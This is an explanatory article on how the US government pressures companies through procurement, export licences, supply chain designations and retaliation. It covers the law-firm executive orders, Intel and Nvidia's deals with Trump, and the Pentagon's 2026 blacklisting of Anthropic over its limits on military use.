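# Political pressure on US companies: how chief executives deal with the White House, how the government can retaliate, and what this does to AI safety policy

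## What the government can do to a company, and what the law forbids

Political pressure on companies is the use or threat of government power to change what a private business does or says. The US federal government has great power over business because it is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, licenses exports, taxes imports, reviews mergers and decides which suppliers the armed forces may use. A chief executive whose company depends on any of these decisions has a reason to stay on good terms with the president and the cabinet, whatever he or she thinks of their policies.

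During Donald Trump's second term, several disputes and deals made this kind of pressure public. In 2025 the president issued executive orders against law firms, and the chipmakers Intel and Nvidia made deals with him. In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) blacklisted Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use that it regarded as safety measures. The dispute matters for AI safety policy, the rules and commitments meant to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. If officials can punish a company for a safety position they dislike, other companies may give up theirs. How far officials can legally go depends on the method they use and on a series of Supreme Court cases involving schoolteachers, a trash hauler and insurance for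 gun owners.

### The instruments

An agency's options against a supplier range in severity from buying from someone else to barring the supplier from all government work or compelling it to do such work. Export licences, tariffs and merger review can affect even companies that sell nothing to the government.

| Instrument | Who decides | What the government must show | Notice to the company | Where the company can go |
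|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The agency's contracting officer | That it followed procurement law and the terms of the competition | News of the award, for bidders | Government Accountability Office or Court of Federal Claims |
| Ending a contract for convenience | The contracting officer | That ending it serves the government's interest | A written notice | A board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |
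| Suspension | A senior agency official | Adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to act | Notice when it takes effect, then 30 days to respond | Federal district court |
| Debarment | A senior agency official | Misconduct or another serious cause, on the balance of the evidence | Notice of the proposal, then 30 days to respond | Federal district court |
| Supply chain exclusion | The head of the agency | A security need that no less intrusive measure would meet | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
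| Defense Production Act order | The president, or an agency acting for the president | A national defence need | The order itself | Federal district court |
| Export licence | The Commerce Department, with other departments | A national security or foreign policy reason | A letter of intent to deny, then 20 days to respond | An appeal inside the Commerce Department; very little court review |
| National security tariff | The president, after a Commerce Department investigation | That the imports threaten national security | A public investigation, with no notice to single firms | Court of International Trade |
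| Merger review | The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission | That the deal may substantially lessen competition | A waiting period, usually 30 days at first | Federal court, where the agency must sue to block the deal |

Agencies have wide freedom to choose their suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) went against the Pentagon on nearly every claim but still treated it as free to choose any AI vendor. Anthropic's own lawyer had told an appeals court in May 2026 that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A losing bidder can protest, but a company that never bid has fewer options. Percipient.ai, which sells computer vision software, complained that an intelligence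 agency and its main contractor had failed to evaluate its product properly. The Federal Circuit ruled 7-4 in August 2025 that only actual or prospective bidders may bring such a protest at the Court of Federal Claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc That Only "Actual Or Prospective Bidders Or Offerors" May Protest At COFC*.

Ending an existing contract is almost as easy. Federal contracts routinely include a clause that lets the government end them for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier recovers its costs and a profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest. To get more, it generally has to prove that the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion, and judges presume that officials acted honestly.

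Suspension and debarment are more severe because they apply across the whole executive branch. Federal procurement rules describe them as protection for the government and forbid using them as punishment. A debarment normally lasts no more than three years, but the company is excluded as soon as an agency proposes it, before the company has responded. Other contractors also generally may not give the company subcontracts worth more than $45,000 on government work.

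A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the government exclude that supplier's products. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), a defence procurement law, lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of national security systems, and the supplier can challenge that decision in a federal district court. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives any agency head a similar power over a wider range of information technology. The 2018 Act normally requires 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, according to four industry groups in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). An agency can act at once if it finds an urgent security need. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that finding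 against Anthropic, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Lawfare. No American company had received a supply chain risk designation before Anthropic, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers', with criminal penalties for wilful refusal. Hegseth raised it with Anthropic in February 2026 as an alternative to exclusion.

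Much of the leverage that licences, tariffs and merger reviews give the government comes from timing and exceptions. Officials can delay a licence application. An exporter they turn down has little recourse in court, because Congress excluded export licensing decisions from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which judges ordinarily review agency actions. Officials can also grant one importer relief from a tariff and refuse it to a competitor. An antitrust agency has to persuade a judge to stop a merger, but a long investigation can continue past the date when the buyer's financing expires.

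The Fifth Amendment sets its own minimum for notice. When officials label a company a security risk and also take away its right to compete for contracts, they must ordinarily let it see the unclassified case against it and reply beforehand, unless the government can show real urgency. The D.C. Circuit applied that rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. But a month later, a panel of the same court accepted prompt notice after the fact as sufficient in Anthropic's case, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

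### Why a threat can be enough

A company's customers and investors react to an official's announcement before a court decides whether he had the power to do what he announced. On February 27, 2026, Hegseth posted on social media that no business working with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for so broad a ban. By then, law firms had sent alerts suggesting that clients reconsider their ties with the company, and more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded that one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Investors raised similar concerns.

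Compliance rules strengthen the reaction. The contract clause that implements FASCSA orders requires contractors to check a government database for new exclusion orders at least every three months. If they find they have used an excluded product in government work, they must report it within three business days and send a plan for dealing with it within ten, according to Mondaq. Many contractors will find it cheaper to remove the product everywhere than to prove which contracts involved it. Some TechNet members reported ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and they had spent weeks trying to work out what the social media posts meant.

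The cost to a company is hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but that forecast comes from a party to the lawsuit. The government pointed to news reports of strong revenue growth between April and June, which are weak evidence either way because a court had suspended most of the restrictions by then.

Anthropic sued on March 9 and on March 26 won a preliminary injunction in California, an order that halts an action while the case is decided. That was very fast for a federal lawsuit, but customers still had to decide what to do during the four weeks before it. The final ruling there came six months to the day after Hegseth's post. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion but agreed to expedite the case. Even so, the case took 200 days from petition to judgment, longer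 than the 180 days the Pentagon had given its own offices to remove Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked on October 13 for en banc rehearing, in which the full appeals court reconsiders a three-judge panel's decision. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18.

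A company that wins in court still faces the threat of retaliation. The California court observed that the Pentagon could enforce even an unlawful boycott by quietly declining to sign future contracts with firms that ignored it. Judges have very little to review when officials never write down their reasons.

### The test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a person or company for protected speech. Such punishment is called First Amendment retaliation, and this motive can make an otherwise lawful government act unlawful. Under the test that federal courts in California use, the person or company bringing the claim must prove that the First Amendment protects the speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

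Protection is strongest for speech on matters of public concern, such as criticism of government policy. When a company is also negotiating with the government, the two sides tend to disagree about which speech is protected. The Pentagon argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected at all. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, rejected this and relied on what Anthropic had told the public and the Pentagon. In FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), a coalition of civil liberties and industry groups argued much more broadly that a company's choices about what its AI model will and will not do are themselves expression, so an official who demands a change to the model is already regulating speech.

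The second element is usually easy to satisfy, since losing a contract would deter most suppliers from speaking, and threats or intimidation can also count. Most disputes are over the third. A company can't prove it just by showing that it criticised an agency and then lost its contract. Judges look at how quickly the government acted and whether officials had expressed hostility to the speech.

If the company proves all three, the burden moves to the government, which can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway for a lawful reason, not just that it could have. The rule comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, a schoolteacher without tenure, had passed a memo about a staff dress code to a radio station and had made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board cited both when it declined to rehire him, and the Supreme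 Court sent the case back to find out whether the board would have let him go even if he had not contacted the station. Without this rule, an employee in trouble could protect his job by saying something controversial just before the decision.

### Contractors and the balance of interests

Courts first developed those rules for public employees. The U.S. Supreme Court extended them to government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners, Wabaunsee County, Kansas v. Umbehr* (1996). Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and criticised its governing board at meetings and in the local papers over landfill charges, public spending and breaches of the state's open meetings law. In 1991 the board voted 2-1 to end his contract. The justices held, 7-2, that a county may not end an existing contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech, even if it could have ended the contract for no reason.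 They reached a similar result the same day in a second contractor case, which FIRE's *O'Hare Truck Service, Incorporated, et al. v. City of Northlake, et al* summarises.

The Court did not give contractors the full protection of an ordinary citizen, however. It applied the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper about school funding. Under that test, courts weigh the speaker's interest in commenting on public matters against the government's interest in getting its work done efficiently. In a contractor's case, the government's interests include reliable performance, a working relationship with the supplier, and freedom from constant supervision by judges. Courts are supposed to give real weight to an agency's reasonable view of those needs.

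The balancing test applies only when the government acts as a customer. According to the opinion on FindLaw, if the board had used its sovereign power against Umbehr as a citizen, it would have had to show that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That standard is far harder to meet, so the outcome of a challenge to a blacklisting depends heavily on whether the court treats it as a buyer's decision or as an act of government over the whole market.

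Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented. He argued that political favour had always played some part in public contracting, and that legislatures were already controlling it with detailed bidding rules, which allow finer distinctions than a constitutional ban. The majority replied that the examples of favouritism were mostly covert and widely condemned, and often illegal, so they could hardly amount to an accepted tradition. Because Umbehr already had a contract, the justices left open whether a company bidding for its first one has any such protection, which is a serious gap for a young AI company seeking its first government customer.

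### Pressure through third parties

Officials can also punish a critic by pressuring the businesses it depends on. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun rights group, accused Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, of doing this. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo allegedly told an insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped serving gun groups. She also issued letters advising insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

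The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that an official may condemn a group as forcefully as she likes and urge others to shun it, but may not use her power over them to punish the group for its views. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's wording and tone, her authority over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The Court called these factors guideposts, not a fixed test.

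The NRA gained little from its victory. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to sources cited in the Wikipedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The court granted Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages if the law was not clearly established when they acted.

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Tarn Mapping sells flood maps to a federal agency for $4 million a year. In June its founder publishes an article accusing the agency of hiding flood risks, and in September the agency drops the company. A March memo in the agency's file records a rival's offer of $3 million and recommends switching in the autumn. Tarn can prove that the article was protected speech and that the company lost the contract. It may even find an email from an annoyed official. The agency should still win, because the March memo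 is good evidence that it would have switched even if the founder had written nothing.

In a second version of the example, there is no memo. The article appears on a Monday. On Tuesday the head of the agency posts online that taxpayers will not fund people who attack public servants, and on Wednesday the agency ends the contract. Its lawyers discover the cheaper rival only during the lawsuit. Under *Umbehr*, what matters is what officials knew and thought when they ended the contract, so the discovery is not a defence, though it may reduce what Tarn recovers. The agency can still argue under Pickering balancing that its needs as a buyer outweigh the founder's right to speak. That argument would be decent if the article had disclosed confidential data, but weak if it had merely embarrassed the agency.

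Suppose, finally, that the head of the agency calls Tarn's other customers and hints that their own government contracts are at risk. Then *Vullo* applies, and the agency can no longer claim to be only a customer choosing a supplier.

### Why courts defer on national security

The outcome in court is harder to predict when the government gives national security as its reason. The Constitution puts the president in command of the armed forces, and judges lack the intelligence reports and expertise to predict how a weapon system or a supplier might fail. They also worry about the harm a mistake could do. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it wrote that the "equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government," MeriTalk reported. The judges weighed what they saw as a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of a court managing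 the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

In a retaliation case, deference makes a judge more willing to believe that officials would have acted anyway, and it adds weight to the government's side in Pickering balancing. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld an executive order against a retaliation claim by a federal employees' union. Talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks about the union, but the order itself did not, and the judges found that the president would have issued it anyway for legitimate security reasons.

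The Supreme Court said in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that judges who defer to the government on security must still decide for themselves what the First Amendment protects. At a hearing in Anthropic's California case, the judge asked whether it would be unconstitutional for officials to end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not say. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered the question already settled, because criticism of the government is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects.

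## The 2025 executive orders against law firms: those that sued and those that settled

In the spring of 2025 President Trump used several of these instruments at once against some of the country's largest law firms, which had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. Four firms sued and nine settled, which makes this the clearest available comparison of the two responses. The comparison is still rough, because eight of the nine firms that settled never received an order, and several of the nine earn much of their money from mergers and other transactions that need federal approval. Those firms had more to lose from a long dispute than a firm like Susman Godfrey, which does little except litigate.

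### What the orders did

The campaign began on February 25 with a memorandum about Covington & Burling, where a lawyer was representing Jack Smith, the former special counsel who had prosecuted Trump. Trump suspended the security clearances of people at the firm who had helped Smith and told agencies to review the firm's contracts. Covington kept Smith as a client and neither sued nor made a deal.

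Broader executive orders against five other firms followed in March and April. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* describes Trump's grievance against each firm. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and hired the research firm behind the Steele dossier, a file of allegations about Trump and Russia. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers from the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Susman Godfrey had represented the voting-machine maker Dominion in its defamation suit against Fox News. A former Paul Weiss lawyer, Mark Pomerantz, had overseen a New York investigation into Trump's finances. Trump also accused the firms of racial discrimination through their diversity programmes.

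Each order imposed nearly the same sanctions. Trump suspended the security clearances that lawyers need to see classified evidence, and restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials. He also told agencies to make government contractors disclose any business they did with the firms, even if it was unrelated to a government contract, and to review the contracts of those that did such business.

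That last instruction was probably the most dangerous, because it reached the firm through its clients. If a manufacturer with large federal contracts discloses that it has hired one of these firms to defend a patent suit, an agency may reconsider contracts worth many times the legal bill. The manufacturer can remove the risk by hiring different lawyers, without any official contacting or threatening it. Five days after the order against it, Paul Weiss told a New Jersey court that a client had dismissed the firm because of the order. Hegseth's ban on military contractors' dealings with Anthropic put similar pressure on that company's customers.

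### Four lawsuits and nine settlements

| Firm | Order (2025) | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | March 6 | Sued March 11 | Judge Beryl Howell struck down the order on May 2 |
| Jenner & Block | March 25 | Sued March 28 | Judge John Bates struck down the order on May 23 |
| WilmerHale | March 27 | Sued March 28 | Judge Richard Leon struck down the order on May 27 |
| Susman Godfrey | April 9 | Sued April 11 | Judge Loren AliKhan struck down the order on June 27 |
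| Paul Weiss | March 14 | Settled March 20 | $40 million of free legal work; Trump withdrew the order |
| Skadden | None | Settled March 28 | $100 million of free legal work |
| Willkie Farr & Gallagher | None | Settled April 1 | $100 million |
| Milbank | None | Settled April 2 | $100 million |
| Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman, Simpson Thacher | None | Settled April 11 | $125 million each |
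| Cadwalader | None | Settled April 11 | $100 million |

Paul Weiss settled even though it had reason to think it could win. Howell had temporarily blocked part of the Perkins Coie order on March 12, two days before Trump signed the one against Paul Weiss. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that a court victory would not solve the problem, because clients would still see the firm as unwelcome in Washington and some had said they would leave. He doubted that the firm could survive a long dispute. His argument is serious because a law firm owns little apart from its relationships, its partners can take clients to a competitor within weeks, and an injunction against the government would not stop nervous clients from leaving.

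To get the order withdrawn, Paul Weiss promised free legal work, an end to its diversity policies, and political neutrality in choosing clients. Trump announced that the firm had also acknowledged wrongdoing by Pomerantz, who denied doing anything wrong.

The eight firms that settled later promised more, at least $100 million each, to avoid orders that Trump had not yet issued, which brought the total to $940 million. The causes they agreed to support included helping veterans and fighting antisemitism. On April 8, Trump said the firms "give me a lot of money considering they've done nothing wrong."

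For each firm that sued, a judge blocked at least part of the order within six days of its signing, and the final ruling came within three months. George W. Bush had appointed two of the four judges, Bates and Leon.

Motive was unusually easy to prove, because the president had signed orders listing the clients, cases and hires he objected to. According to OPB's *Trump's deals with law firms* (2025), Judge Leon found that the order against WilmerHale was meant to impede the firm's work for its clients and did so. Bates concluded that the administration wanted to protect itself from court challenges by discouraging lawyers from taking cases it disliked. Howell also found violations of due process and of clients' right to choose their lawyers. Most of the sanctions had nothing to do with legal services the government was buying, so it could hardly claim the latitude that courts give it as a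 customer.

### The government's defence and the appeals

The Justice Department appealed all four rulings. On March 2, 2026, it moved to drop the appeals, and Susman Godfrey said the administration had "capitulated." The next day the department reversed that decision without giving a reason, though WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders* notes that several news articles had by then described the withdrawal as a major victory for the firms.

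The department argued for broad presidential power in the brief it filed that Friday, which CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms* quotes at length. It said that the president may criticise whomever he likes and judges can't edit his words, that he decides who may see the nation's secrets, and that agencies may investigate companies for racial discrimination that breaks federal civil rights law. It also said that the district judges had struck down every section of every order without considering which parts had lawful uses.

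The government has Supreme Court precedent for its position on security clearances. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) treated the decision to grant a clearance as a judgement for the executive branch. But the government's argument has few limits. When the D.C. Circuit heard the appeals on May 14, 2026, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, said that courts could not review a revocation even if the president had acted because of someone's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). Judge Cornelia Pillard asked about a future Democratic president who revoked the clearance of every lawyer with a Republican client. Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that Kambli considered this unreviewable too, and named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the remedies.

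Paul Clement, solicitor general under George W. Bush, argued for all four firms. He told the judges that lawyers cannot represent clients zealously "while walking on eggshells for fear of reprisals" (AP, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that often sides with business, also supported the firms (Morgan, 2026, *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*).

The panel consists of two Obama appointees, Pillard and Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, and one Trump appointee, Neomi Rao. It had apparently not ruled by November 19, 2026. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that Clement said that day he could imagine the administration going to the Supreme Court, especially if the D.C. Circuit's judges were divided. The injunctions protect the firms in the meantime. A ruling that restored only the clearance suspensions would hurt lawyers who handle classified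 matters, but contractors could still hire the firms without telling anyone.

A separate lawsuit may reveal more about the government's motives. The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation, sued in June 2025, alleging a policy of intimidating the whole profession. Its evidence includes a remark by Karoline Leavitt, then the White House press secretary, that the strategy against the big firms had "proven tremendously successful." On November 16, 2026, Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration either to hand over drafts, memos and emails about the orders and deals or to claim executive privilege over them, according to The Daily Beast's *Karoline Leavitt's Loose Lips Come Back to Bite Trump*.

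### What each group gained and lost

The firms that sued won court orders against the sanctions and kept control over which clients and causes they took on, but they were still harmed. By May 2025 the government had suspended the security clearances of one Jenner & Block lawyer and two at WilmerHale, and court filings mention anxious clients and some lost business. Several firms also told the courts that the orders, if enforced, would in effect bankrupt them. That prediction came from parties seeking an injunction, and it has not been tested because the judges stepped in so quickly.

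The clearest gain for the firms that settled is that Paul Weiss got rid of its order and the others never received one. They may also have given much less than the headline figures. About five months after the first deals, ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals* reported that some of the firms were helping with trade deals but seemed reluctant to take on certain conservative causes, and that some were taking cases against the administration. A Wall Street Journal report, retold in The National Memo's *'Lost Leverage'*, found that many of the promises had gone unmet. Firm leaders have consistently said they still decide which matters they handle, according to Thomas and Scarcella of Reuters.

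It is doubtful that the deals can be enforced. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, and other lawyers told OPB that a deal made under the threat of an unconstitutional order does not bind anyone. If they are right, a firm could stop honoring its deal, but it also couldn't count on the government to keep its side.

Several well-known lawyers left firms that settled. Four partners left Paul Weiss together in May 2025 to start their own firm, and at least two Skadden associates resigned in public protest at its deal. It is harder to say how many of the partner departures the deals caused, because partners often move between firms.

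The evidence about clients is weaker. By June 2025, the press had reported that 11 companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Morgan Stanley, were moving work towards firms that had sued or away from firms that had settled. But moving a few cases may make little difference to a firm that earns billions of dollars a year, and Bloomberg Law, which the ABA Journal cites, saw little outward sign that the deals had affected the firms' business. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing* (2026) confidently concludes that the settling firms lost out, but this is opinion. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law's Trump Deals Pose Ongoing Risks, Keker Leaders Warn*, leaders of Keker, Van Nest & Peters, which competes with the settling firms for recruits, describe departures from Paul Weiss and damage to the settling firms' reputation among law students.

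Further demands are better documented. In late April 2025, soon after the last deals, Trump ordered the attorney general to arrange legal help for police officers, including free work by private firms. Eight of the nine agreements mention law enforcement, so some lawyers expected the administration to send the officers' cases to the firms that had settled.

In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed the nine firms that had settled and the four that had sued for their communications with Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer. Epshteyn had negotiated the deals without holding a government post, and the ABA had been seeking the same material from the administration. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a New York Times report in which an unnamed source says that some of the settling firms feared a new executive order if they resisted. Masnick is a fierce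 critic of the deals, but the subpoenas suggest that settling had not ended the firms' troubles with the administration.

The firms that made deals now face pressure from Democrats as well. Jamie Raskin, who is likely to chair the House Judiciary Committee, has said they can expect subpoenas in 2027, according to The New Republic's *Karoline Leavitt's Words Come Back to Bite Trump in Legal Fight*.

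The orders may have had their largest effect on firms that Trump never named. A Reuters investigation described by Thomas and Scarcella found that dozens of major firms had cut back free legal work, diversity programmes and lawsuits that might bring them into conflict with the president. By July 31, 2025, 46 of the 50 highest-grossing firms had removed or rewritten diversity material on their websites. All four court victories had come by then, but they protected the firms that won, and others still had good reason to avoid becoming the next test case.

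### Anthropic's choice of lawyers

Clients could also punish firms for settling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly decided that the company would stop using Skadden and Latham & Watkins because of their deals with Trump. The decision probably cost the two firms little, since both have many larger clients. But it meant that, well before its own fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic had taken a side in a dispute that mattered to the president.

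WilmerHale was among Anthropic's lawyers when that fight reached court. *Law360's Legal Lions Of The Week* (Penton, 2026) put the firm at the top of the week's list of winners after the California ruling in August 2026. If the D.C. Circuit restores the whole order against WilmerHale, agencies could again require contractors, including Anthropic wherever it still sells to the government, to disclose their business with the firm.

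## Intel and Nvidia: chief executives who bargained with the president

A chipmaker can depend on the government more directly than a law firm does. In the summer of 2025, Intel was waiting for billions of dollars in federal grants, and Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD needed export licences to sell certain AI chips to China. Intel's and Nvidia's chief executives took their problems to Trump in person. By the end of August, Intel had agreed to give the government about a tenth of its shares, and Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from those sales.

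### Two weeks in August

Intel was struggling before the president took an interest in it. Once the world's largest chipmaker, it had largely missed the AI boom and lost about $19 billion in 2024. It planned to recover by building new factories, partly with money from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside more than $52 billion to expand US chip manufacturing. In late 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion for commercial plants and about $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. By June 2025 the company had received $2.2 billion. Trump had called the Act "a horrible, horrible thing" in March, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signalled that he might withhold grants.

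Lip-Bu Tan became Intel's chief executive that same month. On August 5 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the company's chairman about Tan's investments in Chinese technology firms, some with reported ties to the Chinese military. Cotton also raised the record of Cadence, which Tan used to run and which had recently pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Prosecutors never charged Tan. On August 7, after a Fox Business segment on the subject, Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately."

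*Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump*, a Wall Street Journal account reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Intel's leaders contacted the White House immediately. On August 11 Tan met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the Oval Office. He argued that he was not a Chinese spy and that the country needed one of its last homegrown chipmakers. *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a WIRED investigation, says he also promised to put the proceeds of any remaining Chinese holdings into a blind trust. Trump dropped his demand and praised Tan's career.

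It is unclear whether the two men also agreed on a stake that day. Trump later said he told Tan that the United States should be given 10% of Intel and that Tan replied, "I would consider that." Trump said this while celebrating the deal, so it is weak evidence of what Tan agreed to. The letter about the meeting that Tan shared with his board did not mention any such proposal. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who is suing the directors, believes Tan and Trump settled the matter in the Oval Office and the board's later votes were for show.

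The following week is better documented. On August 18 David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Intel's chief financial officer with the government's terms. According to Intel's notes of the call, he warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. Shapiro said the board could refuse, but he could not predict the consequences. He also said the directors should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers. The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), which is hostile to both sides, reports that the directors wanted to renegotiate some terms. They approved the deal that Friday.

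These details became public through Paisner's lawsuit, and he has an interest in making the deal look as bad as possible, but the most damaging words come from Intel's own notes. Intel's lawyers dispute his account of extortion and say that there was some negotiation, with benefits for both sides.

### What Intel gave and what it got

The government put in no money beyond what the Biden administration had already awarded. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its report of the agreement to investors, sets out the exchange:

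| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid CHIPS Act grants for commercial plants | $5,695,000,000 | 274,583,000 | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave payments | $3,174,800,000 | 158,740,000 | $20.00 |
| Total | $8,869,800,000 | 433,323,000 | $20.47 |

Intel's stock closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement. At that price the government's shares were worth about $10.7 billion, or $1.9 billion more than the grants. The 9.9% stake that Intel announced is the number of new shares as a percentage of those already outstanding in June. With the new shares included in the total, the government's stake is about 9%.

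The Commerce Department also received a warrant, a right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. The warrant makes it expensive for Intel to sell the factories that the administration wants it to keep.

Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, argues that Intel got nothing meaningful in return, because it had already earned the grants or had a right to them. Trump's boast that he had paid "ZERO" for the shares supports this argument. But Paisner is only partly right about the commercial grants. By his own figures, Intel had earned and requested $850 million that it had not received by the end of June. The rest depended on milestones, such as finishing a plant, and in July Tan announced that he was slowing construction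 in Ohio. The deal removed the milestones, and Intel (2025) reported receiving the full $5.695 billion on August 27. Immediate cash without those conditions was valuable to a company losing so much money, even if the administration had created some of the uncertainty.

The Secure Enclave portion is harder to defend. Intel must still do the work on the original terms to receive the $3.2 billion, but it also gives the government one share for every $20 it receives. If some of the payments are never made, for whatever reason, the government gets half the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half.

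The government must normally vote its shares as Intel's board recommends. Lutnick had said the stake would carry no voting or governance rights, according to Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025). Paisner sees the arrangement as a gift to the directors, who gained a large block of friendly votes. However, the government can vote as it likes in some cases, including on any proposal that would seriously damage its relationship with Intel.

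Tan kept his job. The Japanese investor SoftBank put $2 billion into Intel that August, partly to please Trump, according to the Journal, and Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in September. No later demand of comparable size on Intel is publicly known. But Trump told the Journal that he should have asked for more, and his administration has since made similar deals with more than 20 large companies, taking stakes worth over $50 billion in total, according to Dagens PS's *Ge Trump 10 procent*.

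### Nvidia, AMD and the price of a licence

Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. The US has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the Biden administration's limits. Nvidia got 13% of its revenue from China, according to Fortune (2025). On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The same restriction applied to AMD's MI308 chip.

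The security argument for the restriction was serious. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese firms were probably already using H20 chips in supercomputers that broke existing controls, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that excluding American chips would only help Chinese chipmakers.

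Huang made that argument to Trump in person. In July Nvidia said it had White House approval to resume sales. In August, after the two men met again, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

The agreement was informal, even though it might involve billions of dollars. In a securities filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. The company had licences by late August but had shipped no H20s under them, and it warned that paying might expose it to lawsuits. The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from buying the chip. It is unclear whether Nvidia ever paid the 15%. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in December that her company was prepared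 to pay it.

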